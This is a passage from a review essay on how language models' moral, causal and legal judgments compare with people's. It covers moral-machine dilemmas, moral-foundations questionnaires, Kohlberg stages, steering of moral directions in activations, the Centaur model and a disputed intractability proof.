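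Among open models, larger ones were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The median distance was 1.2 for all open models, 0.9 for open models with more than 10 billion parameters, and 0.9 for proprietary models.

A model that chose at random would have zero for all nine effects. Based on the rounded human effects in the paper (such as 0.6 for saving humans over pets and 0.5 for saving the young), its distance from people would be about 1.1 to 1.2, so a typical open model was no closer to people than random choice would be. Some of the small models probably had no stable preferences to measure. Oh and Demberg had already found that Llama 2 7B's choices in this experiment depended heavily on how the options were labelled, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto kept the same form of prompt.

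A large distance can also mean that a model exaggerates human preferences rather than disagrees with them. A model that shared all nine human preferences, but with each effect 0.3 stronger, would have a distance of √(9 × 0.3²) = 0.9, the same as the typical proprietary model. GPT-4 exaggerated this way on several features. For example, its effect for saving humans over pets was above 0.9.

Among the stronger models, the more capable ones didn't reliably match people more closely. GPT-4's distance from people was 0.6 to 0.8, while most versions of the newer GPT-4o and o1 were at 0.9 to 1.0. Claude 3 Opus was further from people than Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model in the same family. Updates also had mixed effects. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama doubled its distance between Llama 3 and 3.1, from 0.8 to 1.6.

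The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the size trend that bin Ahmad and Takemoto found depends heavily on small open models, which Kirgis did not test. Models' moral judgments may move closer to people's as the models become able to handle the task, then move away as developers shape the models' values. That would fit both results, but the studies used different dilemmas, and neither included the models of 2026.

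### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing in a model?

According to the theory, the foundations that people endorse in the abstract also produce their judgments of particular acts. So someone who scores high on fairness should object more than others to cheating in an exam. In the study that introduced the vignettes, people's questionnaire scores did predict their judgments, explaining 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in their ratings of each kind of violation.

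Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, ran the same test on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In each run, the model answered the questionnaire and rated 68 vignettes in one conversation, with the questionnaire first in half of the runs. The questionnaire answers explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in ratings for most kinds of vignette, and about 10 per cent at most. Most of the significant relations were between answers about one foundation and ratings of violations of another. In Claude 2.1, for example, answers about purity predicted ratings of every kind of violation, including unfairness. The researchers called this mismatch between abstract values and concrete judgments moral hypocrisy.

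Noisy measurement doesn't explain such a weak relation. If two measures have reliabilities α₁ and α₂, their scores correlate at about √(α₁ × α₂) when the things they measure are perfectly related. GPT-4's average reliabilities were 0.81 for the questionnaire and 0.72 for the vignettes, so a perfect relation would have produced a correlation of about 0.76, which would explain 58 per cent of the variation.

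A more serious problem with calling the models hypocrites is that the test works on people because their values differ, but one model's values may not differ between runs. Suppose a model always rates fairness as important and always condemns cheating, with small random variations. Its abstract and concrete answers would agree, yet they would not correlate across runs, because only the random part varies. GPT-4's reliability of 0.81 suggests that some runs gave consistently higher ratings than others. But each run gave its answers as a list, and a model that starts a list with high numbers may simply continue with high numbers.

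Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem by comparing models with one another. They gave the questionnaire to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked the same models for advice on 227 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a boss has deliberately left some colleagues out of an event, and an employee wonders whether to tell them. Advice to keep quiet counts as favouring authority. GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with human scorers on 88 per cent of a sample of 100.

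Jung and colleagues found at best weak positive correlations between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour, and some negative ones. If the questionnaire measured a model's values, models with higher authority scores should have given more advice that favoured authority. They found the same pattern with two other questionnaires, on sexism and racism, and conclude that developers and researchers shouldn't rely on such scores to predict what a model will do.

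That is sensible practical advice, but the evidence about moral foundations is weaker than it sounds. Jung and colleagues had to drop one model from the advice task, and with 16 models a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Some of the dilemmas are also odd measures of the foundation. In one, advising someone to confront a friend who rarely washes counts as support for purity, though a person who values chastity might well say nothing. The study didn't give the dilemmas to people, so nobody knows whether human scores would have predicted the advice any better.

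They also tested how stable the questionnaire answers were. When they reversed the order of the response options, only 40 to 72 per cent of a model's answers stayed the same. This measure is strict, because a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" counts as a change. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as people.

The scores also depend on the character a model plays. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one persona raised models' average scores for authority and purity, while another lowered their scores on most foundations. A profile measured without a persona therefore describes the model's default character, and a user who gives the model a role may get quite different values.

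### Do a model's reasons fit its choices?

A model can also state a principle while discussing a particular case, and researchers can then check whether its decision follows from that principle. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, on six classic dilemmas. It used Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development instead of moral foundations. In Kohlberg's early stages, people reason from punishment and self-interest, in the middle stages from social expectations and rules, and in the last two from abstract principles such as universal rights.

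Other language models classified more than 600 answers by stage of moral reasoning. They placed 86 per cent in the last two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for people. About half of people reason at stage 4, which centres on rules and social order, but only 10 per cent of the tested models' answers were at that stage. The stage hardly changed from one dilemma to another, whereas people often reason at different stages about different problems.

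In most models, the reasons broadly matched the choices (Cramér's *V* was 0.61 overall). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length. Kasat and colleagues suspect that post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners, a pattern they call moral ventriloquism.

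The high stages fit this explanation, since human raters may well prefer replies that mention dignity and rights. The mismatch is harder to interpret. In Kohlberg's theory, the stage depends on the reasons a person gives for a choice, not on the choice. Someone can refuse to steal a drug for a dying spouse out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights. Linking a choice to a stage therefore requires an assumption that the theory doesn't make, and a model could seem inconsistent merely because the researchers linked its choice to the wrong stage.

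### Looking for moral concepts in the activations

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked at the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They studied seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had two versions of each, one trained only to predict text and one with post-training. Their method had four steps:

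1. Give the model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus others in which someone merely breaks a social convention. Record the activations at the last token of each scenario.
2. Average the activations for one foundation, such as care, and subtract the average for the comparison scenarios. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which the researchers scale to length 1.
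3. Give the model new text and measure how far its activations lie along that direction.
4. Add some of the direction to the activations while the model answers questions, and see whether the answers change.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the care scenarios average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0). Scaling it to length 1 gives the care direction, (1, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 for care because only the first number counts in that direction.

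For the third step, Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral foundation. In all seven text-prediction models, and for all five foundations, the labelled posts scored higher than a baseline for breaches of convention. The standardised difference between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a labelled post would outscore a baseline text about 55 per cent of the time at the low end and 69 per cent at the high end. Guessing would give 50 per cent. So the directions carry information about moral content in everyday language, though some carry very little. These figures come from the layer where each direction worked best, so they somewhat overstate how well the directions work.

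The text-prediction models already had these directions, so post-training can't have created them, but it did change them. After post-training, the care direction separated posts better in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five directions separated posts less well in Qwen2.5 7B.

The activations that Yu and colleagues examined show that a model can represent a moral distinction before it can answer questions about it well, which its answers alone could not have revealed. The text-prediction models that Raimondi and colleagues tested showed almost no Knobe effect, but perhaps only because such models are poor at answering questions. Yu and colleagues didn't test the distinction behind that effect, however.

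They also conclude that their results support theories with several moral foundations over theories based on harm alone, but this is less certain. Scenarios about loyalty mention teams and countries, and scenarios about purity mention bodies and food, so a network could separate them by topic without having separate moral concepts. Someone who thinks all morality is about harm would also expect a model to distinguish betraying a team from defiling a body.

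### Changing the activations

The fourth step matters most because a direction could be present in a network without affecting its answers. Yu and colleagues added or subtracted each direction while the models answered the revised questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. The models kept their general abilities when the changes were moderate.

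They also broke the directions into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders, tools that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In one Llama model, some of the features related to care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. In 17 of the 20 combinations they tested, adding the ten features closest to a foundation's direction changed the answers more than adding the whole direction did.

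The interventions had some of the side effects we would expect from human psychology. In people, the binding foundations are associated with political conservatism, and the researchers found a corresponding link when they changed the models' activations and asked the models about their politics. Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B more than three times as responsive to the interventions, but made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

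Nunes and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's answers to abstract items and its judgments of concrete cases. But Yu and colleagues built their directions from concrete scenarios, and adding those directions changed the answers to abstract items. This shows, as the earlier experiments couldn't, that something inside the models connects the two, even if the connection doesn't appear as a correlation across runs.

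The connection may still be shallow. Adding the care direction might make a model value care more, or it might only make the topic of care more prominent, so that the model agrees more strongly with any statement about it. Testing the model on statements that reject the value, such as "people worry too much about the suffering of others", would distinguish these explanations. A model that valued care more should agree less with that statement, while one reacting only to the topic might agree more.

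The interventions also show that these directions can change a model's answers, but not that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes. A better test of that would be to remove a direction and check whether the model's ordinary moral judgments get worse.

Yu and colleagues measured the effects with questionnaires, but Jung and colleagues found that a model's questionnaire answers poorly predict the advice it gives. One care dilemma in the advice task concerns a gentle family dog that has seriously injured a child. Strengthening the care direction in a model's activations might make it agree more strongly that compassion matters without changing its advice to the owner about whether to put the dog down.

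## What a match or a mismatch implies for theories of machine cognition

Researchers can look inside some models, but most of the evidence about how models judge moral and legal cases is still their answers. Almeida and colleagues sketch an argument that uses those answers to draw a conclusion about theories of machine cognition. The argument depends on whether people and models share the "abstract logic" that leads from a case to a judgment. An abstract logic need not be sophisticated, since even a model that answered at random would count as having one.

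### The argument from mismatch

The argument has four steps:

1. If a model judged by the same logic as people, it would answer as people do on cases built to reveal that logic.
2. On some of those cases, it answers differently.
3. So it doesn't judge by that logic.
4. So human explanations can't be transported to the model, and researchers need new theories of how it judges.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. But step 1 holds only if the model understood the story, the answer format recorded its judgment, the researchers chose the right people for comparison, and they were right about the human logic. When the model's answers differ from people's, any of these assumptions could be false. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in physics.

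When GPT-3.5 chose whichever praise option came last, the format caused the mismatch. Refusals can also cause one. Suppose a model would rate Billy's causal role at 6 in half of its 100 runs and at 4 in the other half, whether or not he breaks a rule. Its average should be 5 in both conditions. Now suppose that when Billy breaks a rule, the model refuses to answer in 40 of the 50 runs that would have produced a 6. That leaves ten 6s and fifty 4s, with an average of 4.33. The model then seems to treat a rule-breaker as less of a cause, although its underlying judgments are the same in both conditions.

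Whether a model appears to match human judgment also depends on which people it is compared with. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o's verdicts were unlike those of federal judges but much like those of law students. A researcher with data only from the judges might have concluded that GPT-4o didn't decide the case the way humans do.

A theory of human cognition can also apply to language models whose answers differ from people's, if some of its parameters can vary. Dettki and colleagues found that the same kind of Bayes net described the causal inferences of people and of most models, but with different values for the strength of the causes.

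Different values can't explain every mismatch, though. The counterfactual-sampling account uses *P*(*B*), the probability of imagining that Billy comes in, and *P*(*S*), the same probability for Suzy. In the motion-detector story, it gives Billy's causal strength as *P*(*B*) when either arrival is enough and as 1 − *P*(*B*)[1 − *P*(*S*)] when both are needed. Raising *P*(*B*) therefore increases his strength in the first case and reduces it in the second. GPT-4 rated Billy as more of a cause in both versions when he broke a rule, so changing *P*(*B*) alone can't reproduce its ratings. *P*(*S*) would also have to rise, but an order to Billy is no reason to imagine Suzy's arrival more readily.

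But GPT-4 could share the human process and add something to it. In the earlier worked example, the boss's order raised Billy's strength by 0.2 when both arrivals were needed and lowered it by 0.4 when either was enough. If GPT-4 also added 0.6 to each change for blame, the changes would be +0.8 and +0.2. Both would then be increases, with the larger one when both arrivals are needed, as in GPT-4's ratings. These numbers are invented, and they don't explain why GPT-4 gave the same rating of 4 in both versions when nobody broke a rule, where the formula gives 0.75 and 0.5. Still, the mismatch shows only that counterfactual sampling can't fully explain GPT-4's ratings, not that GPT-4 lacks the process.

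Some explanations of human judgment depend on limited time or memory. Nunes and colleagues therefore argue that a competent model may differ from people for good reason, as when a four-second deadline doesn't affect its answers. A mismatch of this kind shows that the model lacks the human limit, but its reasoning could otherwise follow the same logic as people's.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 either. Psychologists have rejected many explanations of human judgment, and researchers may be able to apply one of these old theories to a model. For example, a wish to blame Billy explains people's causal ratings poorly but fits GPT-4's better. Almeida and colleagues also recommend assessing alignment separately in each domain, which limits what any single mismatch can show. GPT-4's ratings of Billy, for instance, are not evidence about how it applies rules.

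### Equal answers and different procedures

Conversely, a model that answers as people do need not share their logic, because another logic could produce the same answers. The neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of explanation that help to show why. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses and how it represents the information, and the implementational level covers the hardware.

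Suppose two clerks add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The first adds them one at a time, while the second multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they will agree on every sum of this kind, so their correct answers can't reveal that they compute the same thing by different procedures. But if the numbers go up to 1,000, the first clerk needs about ten times as long as before and the second hardly any longer, so their timing can reveal the difference. Their mistakes would differ too, since only the first clerk can skip a number.

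Psychologists use response times and errors to work out what procedures people follow. Response times are less useful with a model that replies with a single number, because the model does about as much computation for an easy case as for a hard one of the same length.

The question that Almeida and colleagues ask is also ambiguous in terms of Marr's levels. A logic that relates inputs to outputs belongs to the computational level, but their main example, the theory that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, describes a procedure. A model's ratings could fit the counterfactual-sampling formula in every story even if the model imagined no alternatives. Researchers could then use the formula to predict the ratings, but they would be wrong to say that the model reached them as people do.

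A match can still be good evidence when rival explanations predict different answers. For example, people rate Billy lower for breaking a rule when either arrival was enough to cause the outcome, which counts against the blame explanation. The same pattern in a model's ratings would also count against it.

### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70b tuned on psychology experiments to make it match people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained the model to predict each choice. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained additional ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

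They held back 10 per cent of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a participant actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in several kinds of experiment absent from its training, including one on moral decisions.

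Binz and colleagues describe a model that can predict behaviour in any domain as an important step towards a unified theory of cognition. Bowers and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, arguing that Centaur has not faced severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that Bowers's team found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur and people to a digital and an analogue clock, which can agree on the time but work differently.

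The digit test matters because many explanations of human behaviour appeal to limited memory. If Centaur gives human-like answers in an experiment where limited memory shapes people's answers, it must produce them in some other way.

A task with two successive choices raises a similar question about planning. The first choice affects which options come next, and the second may bring a reward. Some people work out where each first choice tends to lead, others repeat choices that were rewarded, and many do both. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it produced the same range of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the human pattern but argues that it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. Training could have created such a mechanism without anyone designing it, so only studying Centaur's internal activity could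 settle this. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations matched human brain activity more closely after the extra training. That suggests the model and the brain share some information, but they could still use different procedures to process it.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The same method could fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's choices with only 35 per cent. The gap doesn't answer the objection, because they trained Centaur on human choices. Training it on the artificial player's choices might well have reversed the result.

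Researchers at Zhejiang University suspect that Centaur learned patterns in the answers without understanding what the tasks required, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. Centaur's success on new experiments is evidence against the crudest version of this criticism, but the criticism gains support from the reworded moral scenarios, where Centaur did poorly, no better than the Llama model it came from.

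The evidence supports Binz and colleagues on prediction and Bowers and colleagues on explanation. A good predictor can still help theorists. If Centaur can predict choices that a theory treats as random, the theory is missing a regularity in human behaviour.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They conclude that no model trained in the near future could match people, even approximately.

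They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution of situations and human behaviours. The samples contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. She needs to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to beat that rate by ε(*n*), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and ε(*n*) = 1/*n*²,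 a program that succeeded 1.01 per cent of the time would be good enough. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a probability that isn't negligible.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so under the standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can solve it.

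Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

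Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which may look impressive but differ from people in a vast number of situations. They apply this conclusion to models of broad capacities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to models of the whole mind. In their view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

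Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's task is to learn from human behaviour, but the step that links her task to Perfect-vs-Chance requires a method that can learn from any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is only one such distribution, and it is highly structured, as when people's chess moves follow the rules. A method might therefore work on human behaviour and fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

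Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with image labels in the proof. The proof would then imply that nobody can train a system to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although researchers did this years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones. These tasks are feasible because images have structure that suits some learning methods.

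The proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, even when a short program for it exists, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. A defender might say that human behaviour must be hard to learn, because people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including ones nobody could infer from the results. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can run arbitrary procedures in their heads, and that the written steps might make the procedures easier to learn if the data included them. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible.

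In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, which reports the experiment with reworded moral scenarios, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) cite the proof as showing that language models must fail to respond like people on some inputs. The models probably do, but the reason to think so comes from experiments like this one. Even a repaired proof wouldn't show which inputs those are. Nobody could have used it to predict that GPT-4 would differ from people when either arrival alone sets off the motion detector and agree with them when both are needed.

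### What causes shared departures

When several models depart from people in the same way, the cause is still unknown. Almeida and colleagues attributed the exaggerated effects to the models' shared architecture. But earlier in the paper, they reasoned that if the correct-answer effect came from the usual training procedure, it should appear in every model. That effect appeared in models from several companies, which is what we would expect whether the cause was architecture or training.

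Besides overlapping text and human feedback, two of the four models shared another kind of training. Anthropic had Claude criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and Google used a procedure loosely inspired by Anthropic's. OpenAI has disclosed little about GPT-4's architecture, so it is unclear how much of its design the other models share.

The models also depart together in some experiments more than in others. In the hindsight experiment with one ending, Claude 2.1's averages correlated at 0.93 with GPT-4's and 0.95 with Llama 2's, but at only 0.75 with people's. In the rule-breaking experiment, GPT-4's averages correlated at 0.92 with people's and at 0.50 to 0.67 with the other models'. An architectural cause could affect hindsight more than rules, but nobody has explained why it would. Differences in what the training text contains, or in what raters reward,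 would produce such variation more naturally. (Noise in the other models' answers may also have lowered their correlations with GPT-4.)

Architecture alone can't explain every departure from human judgment. Only the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed strong omission and yes–no biases, although the other two versions have essentially the same architecture.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to train models from scratch and vary one thing at a time. They could use two architectures, such as a transformer (the standard design for language models) and a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a summary forward. They could also use two bodies of text, one ordinary and one without most discussions of blame and punishment. After the initial training, half of the models would learn from raters' preferences and half only from factual questions and answers, so that all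 of them could use a rating scale. These choices give eight kinds of model. Researchers would train several of each kind, starting from different random weights, and test them all on the same new vignettes.

If a model's architecture causes its judgments to depart from human ones, the size of the departure should depend mainly on the architecture and change little with the training text or the raters' feedback. Likewise, if the text or the feedback is the cause, the size should depend mainly on that factor and change little with the other two. The causes could also combine. For example, raters' preferences might exaggerate an effect only in models trained on a lot of text about blame.

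Training so many large models would be very expensive, and small ones might not judge the vignettes coherently. A cheaper experiment would start with one large model trained only to predict text and vary only its post-training. This would isolate the effect of post-training at a realistic size, but couldn't separate the effects of architecture from those of the training text.

Researchers should also compare the probabilities that models assign to each answer, when these are available. They then wouldn't have to choose a temperature, but Almeida and colleagues couldn't obtain the probabilities for the four models they studied.

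### Theories built for language models

If explanations from human psychology fail for a model, one alternative is to start from the task it was trained to do. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models still show the effects of having learned to predict internet text, even when people use them for other tasks. A model should therefore do better when the task is common, and when the input or the correct answer is a likely piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the cipher works the same way in both cases.

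In law, this theory predicts that models will struggle with rules that give familiar words unfamiliar meanings. If a park bans vehicles and defines a vehicle as anything with fewer than three wheels, bicycles are banned and cars are allowed. A model should apply this definition less reliably than an equally simple ordinary one, because text about vehicles in parks nearly always treats cars as banned.

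Schröder and colleagues make a related argument that because models are trained on sequences of tokens, they can be expected to respond sensibly to similar sequences, but nothing guarantees sensible responses to a similar meaning in different words. Even without a guarantee, models can succeed. Those that Nunes and colleagues tested handled new stories about old rules well, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models make fewer errors with negation, which used to be a classic weakness.

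The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, explains a model's behaviour by the character that post-training brings out. Such a theory predicts that judgments expressing the same trait will change together. Suppose a model prefers inaction because its Assistant character is cautious. Training it to give bolder investment advice should also make it more willing to intervene in moral dilemmas, even if the training included no such dilemmas. The text-prediction theory gives no particular reason to expect this.

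A third approach looks for the internal mechanisms that produce a judgment, as in the experiments that changed models' activations. Theories about these mechanisms can predict the results of an intervention. For example, a single internal signal for wrongdoing might influence judgments of both intention and cause. If so, suppressing it should weaken the Knobe effect and reduce the extra causal responsibility that the model assigns to rule-breakers. If the model uses separate signals, it should be possible to remove one effect without the other.

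All three theories could be true of the same model, because they answer different questions. The text-prediction theory explains why training would produce certain habits, and a mechanism explains how the network carries them out. The character theory is harder to place at one of Marr's levels. It predicts the Assistant's behavior from its traits, much as we ordinarily predict what people will do from what they are like. It also needs independent evidence of those traits, because otherwise a researcher could explain any surprising answer by adding another trait.

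### Evaluating moral competence

Developers have to decide whether to trust a model with moral questions before anyone settles which theory is right. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations.

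They describe three obstacles to measuring competence. The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, for instance by reproducing arguments from its training text. The converse argument has the same weakness, since the right answer can come from the wrong process. Moral multidimensionality means that a good decision often depends on many considerations, some of them not moral. Moral pluralism means that people in different places and traditions reasonably hold different values, while the same model serves all of them.

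Researchers can address the facsimile problem by using cases that are unlikely to be in the training text and that resemble a familiar wrong only on the surface. In one such case, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A model's response could reasonably raise concerns about the resulting family relationships, but it shouldn't object that this is incest. Researchers tested something similar with the reworded scenarios, which replaced shaming an elder with shaving him.

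Such tests provide better evidence than agreement on familiar cases, but they still face the problem raised by Marr's levels: a model that passed could have used a different procedure from the one people use. Each new case makes that less likely if the alternative procedures would have got it wrong. Someone also has to decide which considerations are relevant, and people disagree about this even for a simple rule, such as one about shoes.

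Pluralism also complicates the argument from mismatch. Suppose a model advises families in two countries about caring for elderly parents, and considers what people in each country expect of their children. Its advice in one country would differ from the typical answer in the other. A researcher who compared all of its answers with an American sample would record a mismatch, even if the model was doing what Haas and colleagues think a competent model should do.
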